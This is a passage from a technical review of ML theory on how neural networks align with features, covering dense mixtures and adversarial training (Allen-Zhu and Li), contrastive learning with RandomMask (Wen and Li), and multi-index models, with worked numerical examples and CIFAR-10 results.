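The set N_i contains the neuron's large components. It has at most a constant number of members, and these depend only on the random initialization. For at least order d neurons, N_i has exactly one member, whose coefficient α_ij is at least nearly constant in size. Every β_ij is at most about k/d, and their average over all neurons and features is also about k/d. Only the average is bounded below, so some neurons may contain less of the other features.

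For a neuron with a single large component, Allen-Zhu and Li simplify the formula, up to scale, to

w_i ≈ M_j + (k/d) Σ_{j' ≠ j} w⋆_j' M_j'.

The second term is called the *dense mixture*. With 10,000 features, k = 28 and the constants set to 1, each coefficient in the mixture is 0.0028, but together the 9,999 terms have a length of about k/√d = 0.28. The neuron's cosine with its main feature is therefore 0.96. The mixture's squared length is k²/d, which shrinks like d^(−0.28), so the cosine tends to 1 as d grows, and these neurons meet the definition of single-neuron alignment.

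### Why gradient descent adds the mixture

The mixture points along Mw⋆, the weight vector of the fragile linear classifier. To see why it builds up, take the inner product of the negative gradient for one neuron with Mw⋆. While the mixture is small, this is approximately

E[ℓ'(x) · F(x) · y⟨w⋆, z⟩].

Here ℓ'(x) is the slope of the loss, and F(x) is 1 if the neuron or its mirror image fires and 0 otherwise. The slope is always positive and is largest for inputs that the network misclassifies. Since y is the sign of ⟨w⋆, z⟩, the last factor equals |⟨w⋆, z⟩|. None of the three factors can be negative, so the average is positive for any neuron that sometimes fires, whatever its main feature.

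Suppose a neuron has aligned with feature 1 and fires on inputs that contain it. Those inputs also contain about 27 other features. If w⋆_2 is positive, feature 2 has a positive coefficient slightly more often when the label is 1 than when it is −1. Each update adds the input to the weights if the label is 1 and subtracts it if the label is −1, so the weights accumulate a little of M_2 over many inputs. The same happens with every other feature.

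The features are perpendicular, so the mixture does not come from overlap between them. It would appear even with infinitely many training examples, so overfitting doesn't cause it either. A network without mixtures would also fit the clean data almost perfectly, but gradient descent doesn't reach it, because each step depends only on whether a small change lowers the loss. Allen-Zhu and Li say that training on clean data would add the mixture even if every neuron started at a pure feature.

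### Harmless on ordinary inputs, fatal under attack

An ordinary input contains about 28 features with random signs, so the mixture's contributions mostly cancel. The mixture's inner product with the input is about k/d, or 0.0028, while the neuron's own feature contributes at least 0.19. Removing the mixture would barely change the loss on such inputs. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) proves a similar result for several loss functions, showing that a network needs pure features to reach a small loss on attacked data but can do well on clean data without them.

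An attacker can make the contributions add up instead. The attack in the theorem, δ = −τy Mw⋆/‖Mw⋆‖, shifts every feature slightly toward the wrong label. With length τ = 0.19, it changes each feature by only about 0.002, but the mixture adds up these changes, and its inner product with δ is about 0.05. This is √d = 100 times the response to an ordinary input of the same length.

A shift of 0.05 in one neuron would not matter, but shifts in many neurons can add up. If one neuron is active for each of the 28 features in the input, their mixtures all point the same way, so the shifts total roughly 1.5. The normal output is a sum of 28 terms of about 0.19 with mixed signs, and its size is typically about 1, so the attack reverses most answers. In a network of pure neurons, the same attack would shift each active neuron by 0.002 and the output by about 0.05, and the thresholds would keep the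 other neurons inactive.

In this calculation, the shifts outweigh the output only if k^1.5 is larger than √d, which k = d^0.36 just satisfies. The theorem states that the cleanly trained network's accuracy under attack tends to zero for perturbations slightly shorter than 1/√k. The direction of the attack depends on the task, not the starting weights, so the same perturbation also causes errors in other networks trained on the task. This matches the common observation that adversarial examples transfer between networks.

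### What adversarial training removes

Adversarial training replaces each training input with an attacked version and keeps the correct label. The mixtures respond strongly to attacked inputs, so they now raise the loss, and gradient descent shrinks them.

Allen-Zhu and Li start this procedure from a cleanly trained network. They prove that after on the order of k^(2+c)/η steps, where c is a small constant, the network correctly classifies almost all attacked inputs for perturbations of length up to slightly less than 1/√k. If training uses the fast gradient method, which moves the input in the direction that most quickly worsens the output, the network withstands every perturbation of that length. The weights change by a vanishing share of their total squared length. They call this *feature purification* because training keeps the main features and removes the small mixtures.

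The theorem does not give the exact final weights, because it also covers weak attacks, which may leave part of the mixture in place. Robustness to every perturbation implies only that any remaining mixture is harmless.

Allen-Zhu and Li also prove that this network's neural tangent kernel does about as badly as guessing under attacks that change each coordinate by at most 1/k^100, even on noiseless, linearly separable data. Adversarial training makes the ReLU network robust to changes of about 1/k^1.76 per coordinate because its thresholds can remove small signals. Neither the kernel nor a constant-degree polynomial can do this.

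### Tests on image classifiers

Allen-Zhu and Li tested purification on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-34, a deep image classifier, on clean images before the slash and on attacked images after it.

| Limit on the attack | Clean training | Adversarial training from random weights | Adversarial training from cleanly trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
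| 4/255 per pixel value | 93.9% / 0.0% | 82.3% / 61.4% | 83.9% / 61.9% |
| 8/255 per pixel value | 93.9% / 0.0% | 71.6% / 45.7% | 73.7% / 46.0% |
| total length 0.5 | 93.9% / 0.0% | 78.3% / 59.8% | 79.2% / 60.0% |
| total length 1 | 93.9% / 0.0% | 64.3% / 42.3% | 65.5% / 42.2% |

Adversarial training works about equally well from either starting point. This fits the idea that clean training has already found most of each feature. But a network could reach the same accuracies by discarding its old features and learning new ones, so the weight vectors are better evidence.

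If purification is correct, most neurons' weight vectors should have a small cosine with their random starting values, and their values after clean training should have a large cosine with their values after adversarial training. Different neurons' weight vectors should also have small cosines with each other. Allen-Zhu and Li report this pattern in AlexNet and ResNet-34. In the ResNet-34 experiment, robustness differed greatly despite the similar weight vectors. The cleanly trained networks had more than 80 per cent accuracy on clean images and 0 per cent under attack. After adversarial training, accuracy was more than 65 per cent on clean images and more than 42 per cent under attack.

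These cosines compare each neuron with an earlier version of itself. They cannot show that the neuron aligns with a feature, because nobody knows the matrix M for photographs. A cosine of 0.8, which the researchers give as an example of a large one, corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees, whereas in the theorem the change tends to zero. The researchers also stopped adversarial training as soon as the network reached the target accuracy, because in a longer run neurons could change too much or even swap places. Part of the similarity may therefore be due to stopping early.

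To study deeper layers of ResNet-34, they first trained the whole network adversarially for 50 passes through the data. They then froze the layers below a chosen one, gave the rest new random weights and trained those on clean images. Accuracy under attack was again zero, even though the lower layers were still robust, so clean training of the upper layers alone was enough to make the network vulnerable.

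In the test closest to the theory, the researchers used adversarially trained weight vectors as a dictionary and reconstructed perturbations as sums of as few of these vectors as possible. Perturbations that fooled cleanly trained networks needed more vectors than those that fooled adversarially trained ones, as the theory predicts if the perturbations for cleanly trained networks exploit dense mixtures. Images that strongly excite a deep neuron also became more recognisable after adversarial training. In one example, a car mixed with other patterns became a plain car.

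### Purified features or discarded ones

Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, use the dense mixture to explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. They suppose that a class has two features, and some images show both while others show only one. A network that has learned the first feature already classifies the images with both correctly. Learning the second always lowers the error on clean images, because it helps with those that show only the second. But in adversarial training, the second feature at first comes with a mixture that training has not yet purified, which can cause errors on attacked images that the network used to classify correctly. If these new errors outnumber the corrected ones, adversarial training does not push the network to learn the second feature.

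In Zhou and Pei's numerical example, 40 per cent of images show only one feature, and their formula implies that learning the second raises the error under attack by about 0.15. An attack on the new feature produces a response of 2.4 through its mixture, while the feature itself produces a response of 1. The result depends on numbers that Zhou and Pei chose, so the example shows that the effect is possible but not how large it is in a trained network. They also describe k as the number of image classes, although in the original theorem it is the number of features in an input.

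*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024), which shares an author with the original theorem, finds that adversarial training removes whole features. In its setting, each class has a robust feature that is strong but appears in few patches of an image, and a non-robust feature that is weak but appears in many. The activation function is cubic for small inputs, so a neuron's correlation with a feature initially grows in proportion to the sum of the cubed strengths over all patches. Two patches of strength 1 give a sum of 2, while 10,000 patches of strength 0.1 give 10. Li and Li assume that the non-robust feature has a much larger sum, so standard training mainly learns that feature. They then prove that adversarial training suppresses it and strengthens the robust one.

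Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. He multiplied 30 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2. At all four sparsity levels he tested, adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features. Standard training dropped none at the two highest levels.

These results are compatible with purification because the strength of the attack relative to the features differs between them. Elimadi's attacks had a length of 10 per cent of the average input, or roughly 1, while a weak feature never exceeded 0.2. In Li and Li's model, the attack is about as strong as the non-robust feature and can replace it with another class's non-robust feature. In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, even the weakest occurrence of a feature is stronger than the attack, so the network can become robust without giving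 up any feature.

A rival explanation is that superposition causes adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that small networks with more superposition were easier to fool, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. The mechanism resembles the dense mixture, because overlapping features slightly activate one another. According to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), this interference does little harm on natural inputs because few features occur together, but an attacker can activate combinations that never occur naturally.

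Allen-Zhu and Li prove that adversarial examples can arise without superposition, in a model with perpendicular features and no more features than dimensions. Superposition may still be the main cause in real networks, but this is hard to test because, as Gorton and Lewis acknowledge, nobody can yet vary it directly in such networks. They counted active features in ResNet18 with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned directions. A strong attack raised the average count in ResNet18's last stage from 126 to 351. Dense mixtures could produce a similar increase, because attacks that exploit them change many features at once.

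## Contrastive training learns meaningful features only when augmentation removes the noise

In supervised training, noise is unrelated to the label, so its contributions to the weight updates largely average out. Wen and Li analyse contrastive learning, which uses no labels, on data in which the noise vector is much longer than the signal. A network trained on unaltered inputs ends up with weights that consist almost entirely of noise, but if the same network is trained on two random halves of each input, every feature gets at least one neuron of its own.

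### How contrastive learning works

Contrastive learning trains a network to tell which inputs come from the same example. Researchers make two altered copies of an example, such as two crops of one photograph. The alteration is called *augmentation*, and the two copies, or *views*, form a positive pair. Unrelated examples serve as negatives. Training makes the network's outputs more similar for the two views and less similar for a view and a negative. Negatives can be easy to obtain, because many methods reuse the other examples in the same training batch, as *The Power of Contrast for Feature Learning* (2021) describes.

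Wen and Li's network has one layer, and its neurons' outputs together form the *representation* of x, f(x) = (h_1(x), …, h_m(x)). Each neuron has its own threshold b_i and pairs a ReLU with its mirror image, so reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output. This suits the data model, in which every feature is equally likely to occur with either sign.

The similarity of two inputs is the inner product of their representations. Let x⁺ and x⁺⁺ be the two views, and let B be the set that contains x⁺⁺ and all the negatives. The loss is

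L = −τ log( e^(⟨f(x⁺), f(x⁺⁺)⟩/τ) / Σ_{x in B} e^(⟨f(x⁺), f(x)⟩/τ) ).

The fraction is the positive view's share of the total over B. The temperature τ determines how large a difference in similarity must be to noticeably change that share. With τ = 1 and four negatives, an untrained network whose similarities are all zero gives the positive view a share of 0.2, and the loss is 1.61. If the positive similarity rises to 3 and the others stay at zero, the share is 0.83 and the loss is 0.18.

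When Wen and Li compute the gradient, they treat the representation of x⁺⁺ and the negatives as fixed. Each training step then changes a weight vector as follows:

w_i ← (1 − ηλ) w_i + η E[ (h_i(x⁺⁺) − Σ_{x in B} p(x) h_i(x)) · F_i(x⁺) · x⁺ ].

Here p(x) is x's share of the total over B, and F_i(x⁺) is 1 if the neuron fires on x⁺ and 0 otherwise. The step adds the first view to the weights, multiplied by the neuron's output on the second view minus its weighted average output over B. A pattern therefore builds up in the weights if the neuron's output on one view tends to be stronger when the pattern is present in the other.

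Earlier guarantees for contrastive learning did not address augmentation. According to *The Power of Contrast*, they relied on conditional independence or a variant of it, meaning that the two views share nothing except, for example, their class. Wen and Li object that drawing positive pairs independently from one class amounts to supervised learning. In their model, both views come from a single input, so they can share its noise as well as its features.

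### Training on unaltered inputs

Without augmentation, both views are the input x. Early in training, the weights are so small that all similarities are close to zero and all shares p(x) are nearly equal. A neuron's average output over B is also close to zero, because positive and negative outputs are equally likely. With b_i = 0, the average update is therefore ηE[⟨w_i, x⟩x]. The weights grow along each direction at a rate proportional to the average squared size of the inputs along that direction.

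Along a noise direction, this rate is the noise variance, which is of order √(log d)/d. Along a feature, it is the same variance plus the feature's contribution, which is of order (log log d)/d. The ratio of the two rates is 1 + (log log d)/√(log d), which tends to 1 as d grows. All directions then grow at almost the same rate, and the weights keep their initial mix of features and noise. With 1,000 features and a million coordinates, 99.9 per cent of a random weight vector's squared length is in noise directions.

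The loss still falls almost to zero, because a network that responds only to noise can pick out the positive pair every time. Both members of the pair contain the same noise, while the noise vectors of two different inputs are nearly perpendicular. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions* (2021) explains more generally why a network can reach a low value of the standard contrastive loss while using shortcuts that discard features.

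For this case, Wen and Li compare f(x), the representation of a full input, with f(ξ), the representation of its noise alone. They prove that, with high probability, the cosine between the two is at least 1 minus a term that shrinks like a power of 1/d. Deleting every feature from the input would therefore barely change the direction of the representation. Changing the threshold does not help, as long as the neurons still fire.

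They then freeze the network and train a linear predictor on its representations to predict either the number ⟨w⋆, z⟩ or its sign, which was the label in Allen-Zhu and Li's task. The average squared error for the number stays above a constant, and the predictor reaches no meaningful accuracy on the sign, however many labelled examples it gets.

The approach to this limit is slow. With d = 1,000 and the constants set to 1, features still grow 1.7 times as fast as noise. If the noise part of a weight vector grew a hundredfold, the feature part would grow almost 3,000-fold, and its share of the squared length would rise from 0.1 per cent to about 47 per cent. With a trillion coordinates instead of a million, the share would stay below one in a million. The theorem requires noise directions to outnumber features by a wide margin, so it sets the number of coordinates, d_1, to a large power of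 d.

### Two views with no coordinate in common

RandomMask, the augmentation that Wen and Li analyse, is a simplified version of random cropping. It assigns each coordinate of the input to one of the two views by a fair coin toss, sets the missing coordinates of each view to zero and doubles the rest:

x⁺ = 2Dx and x⁺⁺ = 2(I − D)x,

where D is a diagonal matrix of random zeros and ones and I is the identity matrix.

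The noisy vertical edge from the four-pixel example was x = (0.6, −0.5, 0.4, −0.3). If the top left and bottom right pixels go to the first view, the two views are (1.2, 0, 0, −0.6) and (0, −1.0, 0.8, 0). A neuron with weight vector M_1, the vertical edge, has an inner product of 0.9 with both views, the same as with the full patch. The noise in the two views is (0.2, 0, 0, 0.4) and (0, 0, −0.2, 0). The views use different pixels, and the noise is independent across pixels, so the noise in one view carries no information about the noise in the other.

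Augmentation breaks the correlation between the two views' noise but preserves the correlation between their features. Wen and Li call this principle *feature decoupling*. With b_i = 0, neuron i's correlation with feature j still grows at the rate E[z_j²], the average squared size of the feature's coefficient. Along a noise direction, the growth term falls to an error of order ‖w_i‖/d_1, up to powers of log d.

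Features that are perpendicular over all pixels may not be perpendicular over the half that masking keeps. The horizontal edge M_2 has an inner product of zero with the full patch, but 0.9 with the first view and −0.9 with the second. This effect nearly disappears in high dimensions, where the inner product between one masked feature and another is of order 1/√d_1, or about 0.001 with a million coordinates.

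This estimate requires every feature to be spread thinly over the whole input, so Wen and Li assume that no entry of M_j is much larger than 1/√d_1. A feature confined to one pixel would appear in only one of the views, and RandomMask would remove it along with the noise. RandomMask would not remove noise that all pixels share, such as a colour tint over a whole photograph, because it appears in both views.

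### What each neuron contains after training with RandomMask

The main theorem covers a network with d^1.01 neurons and a number of negatives polynomial in d. At any step between d^1.01/η and d^1.99/η, every neuron has the form

w_i = Σ_{j in N_i} α_ij M_j + Σ_{j not in N_i} α'_ij M_j + Σ_j β_ij M_j^⊥.

As in Allen-Zhu and Li's formula, N_i contains the neuron's few large components. Their coefficients lie between τ/d^c and τ, with c below 1/1000. Each remaining feature coefficient is a vanishing fraction of ‖w_i‖/√d, and each noise coefficient is a vanishing fraction of ‖w_i‖/√d_1. There are d features and fewer than d_1 noise directions, so the squared coefficients in each group add up to a vanishing fraction of ‖w_i‖².

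Every feature has neurons devoted to it alone. The number of neurons with a large component along any one feature is a vanishing fraction of d^0.01, the average number of neurons per feature. The theorem puts no lower bound on the small coefficients, so it does not predict the dense mixture that Allen-Zhu and Li found in supervised training.

Noise now changes the representation by at most about 1/√d, while the features alone give it at least a constant length for almost every input. A linear predictor on top of the frozen network succeeds at both tasks with about d^1.001 labelled examples, whereas linear regression on the raw inputs could need as many as d^100. Wen and Li conclude that contrastive and supervised training learn similar features if the augmentation leaves the features intact and the labels mostly depend on them.

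### All features first grow at the same rate

The proof has three stages, and the neurons that will align with each feature are already identifiable from the random starting weights. Let P_i be the length of the starting weight vector's projection onto the feature subspace. Wen and Li define two sets of neurons for each feature M_j, written here with a script letter:

- 𝓜_j contains every neuron with ⟨w_i, M_j⟩² ≥ c_2 P_i² (log d)/d.
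- 𝓜_j⋆ contains every neuron with ⟨w_i, M_j⟩² ≥ c_1 P_i² (log d)/d whose squared correlation with every other feature is at most c_2 P_i² (log d)/d.

The constants satisfy c_1 > c_2 > 2, and both are close to 2. Neurons in 𝓜_j⋆ are certain to learn the feature, and no neuron outside 𝓜_j can learn it. The count of lucky neurons from Allen-Zhu and Li's proof guarantees that no 𝓜_j⋆ is empty and no 𝓜_j is large.

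During the first stage, b_i stays at zero. Let q be the probability that a given feature occurs, which is of order (log log d)/d. The induction hypothesis has three parts:

| Bound at every step t of the first stage | What the proof uses it for |
|---|---|
| The squared length of the noise part exceeds its starting value by at most a vanishing fraction | The noise becomes a negligible share of the weights as the features grow |
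| The squared length of the feature part is at most P_i²(1 − ηλ + ηq)^(2t), plus an error of order P_i²/d | The weights stay small, so the shares p(x) stay nearly equal and the negatives have almost no effect |
| The squared length of the feature part is at least the same expression, minus an error of the same order | All neurons grow at the same speed, so the stage can end for all of them together |

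To extend these bounds by one step, Wen and Li compute the update for each direction. The update multiplies every feature correlation by 1 − ηλ + ηq and every noise correlation by 1 − ηλ, up to small errors. The errors can matter only for features whose correlation with the neuron is extremely small to begin with, and these features add very little to the total. This is the linear growth of the toy race, in which no correlation gains on another.

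The stage lasts until every weight vector is more than 1,000 times its original length. In the example with a million coordinates, a weight vector of length 1 starts with a feature part of length 0.03 and a noise part of length almost 1. By the time the feature part has reached a length of 1,000, the noise accounts for only a millionth of the squared length. (The appendix also gives an earlier stopping time, when the squared length has only about doubled. Noise would then still make up about half of it, which is too much for the bounds that follow.)

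Theorem C.1 in the appendix describes the outcome. For a neuron in 𝓜_j⋆,

|⟨w_i, M_j⟩| ≥ (1 + γc_0) √(2 log d/d) ‖w_i‖,

and for a neuron outside 𝓜_j,

|⟨w_i, M_j⟩| ≤ (1 − γc_0) √(2 log d/d) ‖w_i‖,

where γ and c_0 are small positive constants. With d = 1,000, the level between the two bounds is a cosine of 0.12. The neuron now lies almost wholly in the feature subspace but hardly favours any feature within it.

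The theorem also states that each noise direction has a cosine of at most order √(log d/d_1) with the neuron, and that only a small fraction of the features have even moderately large correlations with it. These facts and the two earlier cosine bounds are the starting conditions for the second stage.

### A rising threshold lets only the leader grow

Wen and Li place the threshold between the two bounds at the start of the second stage. At each step they multiply it by 1 + η/d or by the growth factor of ‖w_i‖, whichever is larger, until it reaches a set ceiling. They leave open how a trained bias would behave, but report that in synthetic experiments the bias rises with augmentation and falls without it.

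The second stage relies on the five-part induction hypothesis set out earlier. The hypothesis bounds each noise correlation, which limits how much noise can return to the weights once the threshold b_i is positive. Its lower bound implies that a winner fires on both views almost every time its feature occurs. The neuron's output on the second view is then about c_j − b_i, where c_j is its correlation with the feature, so c_j grows by about ηq(c_j − b_i) per step. The other correlations grow by a fraction of at most η/d divided by a power of log d, while the threshold rises by a fraction of at least η/d, so the threshold outgrows them.

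A winner must also grow faster than the threshold. Its relative growth per step is ηq(1 − b_i/c_j), so with q = (log log d)/d, it stays ahead only if (1 − b_i/c_j) log log d is greater than 1. Any fixed lead is enough once d is sufficiently large, because log log d grows without limit, but that growth is extremely slow. At d = 1,000, log log d is only 1.9, so a correlation would have to be more than twice the threshold to stay ahead. If the correlation were only 1 per cent above the threshold, log log d would have to exceed 100. A slower schedule for the threshold would reduce the requirement, but with the paper's schedule, the argument applies only at sizes far beyond any real network.

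The stage ends when some neuron's squared length has grown by a factor of d. At first, the neuron's correlation with the winning feature is such a small part of its weight vector that its growth hardly affects the total length, and the threshold rises much faster than the length. Later, the winning feature accounts for almost all the growth in length. Suppose d = 1,000 and a neuron starts the stage with length 1 and a correlation of 0.12 with its feature. If the rest of the vector stays at a length of about 1 while the total reaches √1,000 ≈ 31.6, the cosine with the feature is 0.9995.

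Wen and Li prove that by this point every sure winner has at least a constant fraction of its length along its own feature. They also prove that no neuron's correlation with that feature exceeds the strongest sure winner's by more than a constant factor. This bound prevents a borderline neuron from taking over the feature in the final stage.

### How noise returns through the threshold

RandomMask makes the noise in the two views independent, which cancels its effect on the weights when the threshold b_i is 0. A positive threshold links the noise in the two views indirectly, through the features. Wen and Li explain that the noise in each view is correlated with the features in that view, because the neuron fires only when features and noise together exceed the threshold. The features are correlated across the views because both views come from the same input.

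For example, suppose the threshold is 1, a feature contributes 0.8 to the neuron's inner product with each view, and noise contributes either 0.3 or −0.3, independently in the two views. The neuron fires on the first view only if the noise there is 0.3, and its output on the second view is 0.1 if the noise there is also 0.3 and zero otherwise. In every nonzero update, the first view therefore contains noise that agrees with the neuron's weights, and adding this view to the weights strengthens that noise. If the feature has the opposite sign, all the signs are reversed and the effect is the same.

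With a threshold of zero, the neuron would respond to the second view regardless of the noise in the first, and the noise would cancel on average. The noise would also cancel if the feature contributed 2 instead of 0.8, because the neuron would then exceed the threshold of 1 in all four combinations of noise. Noise therefore fails to cancel mainly on inputs near the threshold, and the gaps in the induction hypothesis make such inputs rare.

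Lemmas A.2 and A.3 turn this into a comparison of growth rates. In sketch form, leaving out the step size and the subtraction of b_i, they give

growth along a winning feature ≈ (⟨w_i, M_j⟩ ± ‖w_i‖/√d_1) · E[z_j² F],

growth along a noise direction ≈ (⟨w_i, M_j^⊥⟩ ± ‖w_i‖/√d_1) · E[⟨ξ, M_j^⊥⟩² F],

where F is 1 if the inner product with the full input exceeds the threshold in size and 0 otherwise. The errors in brackets hold up to powers of log d.

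The brackets differ greatly in size. With 1,000 features and a million coordinates, a winner's correlation at the start of the stage is about 0.12 times the length of the weight vector, while 1/√d_1 is 0.001. The averages also differ. The neuron almost always fires when a winning feature occurs, so the threshold removes very little from E[z_j² F]. A single noise direction barely affects whether the neuron fires, so its average is roughly the noise variance times the small probability of firing.

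The formal noise bound limits growth in each direction to about η‖w_i‖/(d√d_1) per step, times the larger of the firing probability and about 1/√d. The stage lasts on the order of d/η steps, up to logarithmic factors, so even if the noise grew at every step, the total gain would be at most about ‖w_i‖/√d_1, the level the induction hypothesis allows.

### Negatives stop the growth

In the third stage, the weights are large enough for similarities to differ noticeably, so the shares p(x) are no longer equal. Let S_j be the sum of ⟨w_i, M_j⟩² over all neurons in 𝓜_j. S_j is roughly how much feature j adds to the similarity of two inputs that contain it with the same sign.

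For an input with only feature j, again with d = 1,000 and the constants equal to 1, about one negative in 1,000 contains the feature with the same sign. At S_j = 3.5τ, these matching negatives make up about 3 per cent of the total over B, so they hardly affect the update. Their share rises to about half at S_j = 6.9τ, which is τ log d, and to 99.9 per cent at S_j = 13.8τ. A neuron's weighted average output over B is then almost equal to its output on the positive view, so the difference between the two, which drives the update, nearly disappears.

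Wen and Li prove that the winners' correlations keep growing while S_j is below a certain constant times τ log d. They also prove that above a larger constant times τ log d, the remaining growth is too weak to overcome the penalty on large weights. Each feature therefore settles at a strength of around τ log d, whichever neurons represent it.

The induction hypothesis for this stage has seven parts. In the table, Ξ, a very small power of d, is an upper limit on the number of neurons in any 𝓜_j.

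| Bound at every step of the third stage | What the proof uses it for |
|---|---|
| A sure winner has at least a constant fraction of its length in its own feature | The neuron stays aligned while growth slows |
| Every weight vector has at most constant length | No single neuron can dominate the similarities |
| S_j is at most of order τ log³ d | The strength of each feature cannot run away |
| A sure winner's correlation is at least a constant fraction of the largest in 𝓜_j | Other neurons cannot take over the feature and leave the winner to shrink |
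| A neuron outside 𝓜_j has a correlation of at most order ‖w_i‖/(√d Ξ⁵) with M_j | The other features together remain a vanishing share of the weights |
| Each noise correlation is at most of order ‖w_i‖/(√d_1 Ξ⁵) | The noise together remains a vanishing share of the weights |
| The threshold is at least ‖w_i‖/√d times a power of log d | The neuron ignores the sum of all its small correlations |

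The last three bounds together imply that, except with negligible probability, a neuron fires only if one of its few features is present. Few neurons are therefore active on any input, which makes the gradient much easier to calculate. Wen and Li split the gradient along M_j into contributions from feature j, the other features, the overlap that masking creates, and the noise. They then show that the last three contributions are too small to change which features dominate.

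The proof of the next step establishes the seven bounds in sequence. It first bounds the small correlations, and the winner's share of the weight vector follows from them. It then caps S_j and compares the neurons in 𝓜_j, which together give the limit on length. The final bound follows from the threshold schedule.

This works only if the penalty λ lies in a narrow range. Unwanted feature correlations gain up to about η/d² per step, and the penalty removes ηλ times their current size, so they level off at about 1/(d²λ). This is below 1/√d only if λ is larger than d^(−1.5). But λ must also be smaller than the features' growth rate, which is of order (log log d)/d, or the features would never grow. Wen and Li therefore choose λ between d^(−1.499) and d^(−1.001).

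The proof that the loss also converges compares the network with an ideal one in which every sure winner points exactly along its feature and all other neurons are zero. The average loss over the stage is at most of order 1/log d. The guarantee ends at d^1.99/η steps, so the neurons may change later.

### Crops and colours in photographs

Wen and Li tested feature decoupling on CIFAR-10 with two augmentations. One crops and resizes a photograph, and the other distorts its colours by shifting them or turning the picture grey. Colour is a useful test because, like the tint in the four-pixel patch, it tends to be the same in two crops of one picture.

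Without augmentation, the weights moved away from their random starting values, but pictures of the learned features showed no recognisable pattern. With cropping alone, some meaningful features appeared, but the neurons still contained a dense mixture of colours. Adding colour distortion removed part of this mixture and made edges and shapes clearer. The theory predicts this order because an augmentation can remove only the patterns that it makes different between the two views.

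The researchers also plotted the representations of Wide-ResNet, a deep image classifier, in two dimensions. The images formed separable clusters only when the augmentation was strong enough. In AlexNet, neurons in the second to fifth layers fired on fewer images when training included colour distortion, whereas networks trained with labels had sparse activity with or without augmentation.

The theorem predicts sparse firing, but a neuron that combines a few rare patterns would also fire sparsely. The evidence that neurons learn single features comes mainly from the pictures, which viewers have to interpret, because computing cosines would require a known matrix M. The experiments also don't test RandomMask itself on photographs.

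In the higher layers of Wide-ResNet, contrastive and supervised training produced features with similar shapes, but the supervised features were more colourful. Wen and Li used colour distortion only in the contrastive training. This fits their account that both methods learn the features that survive augmentation, and that labels can also preserve colours that help identify the class.

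## The view that training finds a shared subspace, not separate directions

Wen and Li, like Allen-Zhu and Li, build their inputs from sparse features, so the directions M_j already stand out in the data. If no direction in the inputs is special, a network must learn from the labels which directions matter. Labels often determine a subspace but no particular set of axes within it. In that case the layer as a whole aligns with the subspace, while each neuron's position within it depends on the random initialization.

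### Targets that depend on a few directions

The standard setting for this view is the multi-index model, in which the label is

f(x) = g(Uᵀx).

A multi-index model computes a label by applying a link function g to the inner products of a d-dimensional input with r directions, the columns of U, where r is much smaller than d. When r = 1, it is called a single-index model. For example, f(x) = x_1x_2 in 1,000 dimensions has r = 2 because it depends on only two coordinates. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Learning Multi-Index Models via Harmonic Analysis* (2026) splits learning such a target into finding the subspace, which is the only high-dimensional task, and then estimating g on it.

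A single-index target fixes its direction up to sign. *Supporting Evidence for the Adaptive Feature Program across Diverse Models* (2025) notes that a target with more directions is ambiguous, because rotating the columns of U within their subspace and adjusting g to match gives the same function. For example, if u = (x_1 + x_2)/√2 and v = (x_1 − x_2)/√2, then x_1x_2 = (u² − v²)/2, so the labels fit the features x_1 and x_2 as well as they fit u and v.

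Isotropic Gaussian inputs don't favour any axes. Their coordinates are independent normal variables with the same variance, so their density depends only on their length, and rotating all the inputs leaves their distribution unchanged. Gaussian starting weights have the same symmetry, and plain gradient descent preserves it, because rotating the inputs and the starting weights together rotates the trained weights in the same way. If the target is also unchanged by rotations within the subspace, as x_1² + x_2² is, then every trained layer is exactly as likely as a copy of it rotated within the subspace, so training cannot favour any axes there.

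Some link functions break this symmetry. On the unit circle, x_1⁴ + x_2⁴ equals 1 on both axes but only ½ halfway between them, so the axes are special. Ren and Lee (2024), in *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models*, study targets of the form Σ_k φ(⟨v_k, x⟩), with P perpendicular directions v_k. If φ is purely second-order (a square minus a constant), the sum depends only on the length of the input's projection onto the subspace, and no method can recover the v_k. If φ also has a term of higher order L, the directions are recoverable. Let c_p and c_q be a neuron's correlations with two of them. In Ren and Lee's simplified analysis, which combines a second-order term with one term of order L,

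d/dt log(c_p²/c_q²) = 2L(c_p^(L−2) − c_q^(L−2)).

The second-order term has dropped out because it produces only linear growth, as in the earlier toy race. This term pulls a neuron into the subspace, and the higher-order term then widens the lead of the largest correlation. Ren and Lee prove that a network can learn the subspace first and the directions afterwards, using on the order of dP^(L−1) examples, up to logarithms. Without the second-order term, the known guarantee requires on the order of Pd^(L−1). With d = 1,000, P = 10, L = 4 and the constants set to 1, that is a million examples instead of ten billion. For these targets, learning a shared subspace is a step toward single-neuron alignment, much like the first stage in Wen and Li's proof.

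### What one large gradient step achieves

Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, show how much a network gains from learning the subspace alone. Their target is a polynomial of degree p in r directions, with isotropic Gaussian inputs. They subtract the best constant and linear fit from the labels and initialize a two-layer ReLU network to output zero. They then take one large gradient step on the first layer, with a weight penalty that exactly cancels the starting weights, and afterwards train only the output weights.

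After the step, each neuron's weight vector is approximately proportional to a_j H w_j, where w_j is the neuron's starting weight vector, a_j is its output weight (1 or −1), and H is the average matrix of second derivatives of the target. The target doesn't vary outside the subspace, so H maps every vector into it. The error is of order √r/d, while the main term is of order 1/√d.

For f(x) = x_1x_2, the matrix H swaps the first two coordinates and sets the rest to zero. A neuron that starts at (0.02, 0.05, …) ends up pointing along (0.05, 0.02, 0, …) or in the opposite direction. In 1,000 dimensions, the first two coordinates account for 0.2 per cent of a typical neuron's squared length before training and nearly all of it afterwards. But the neuron's angle within the plane of those two coordinates is as random as before. About 22 per cent of neurons end up within 10 degrees of one of the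 two axes, as expected by chance. Damian and colleagues therefore compare the layer to random features confined to the subspace.

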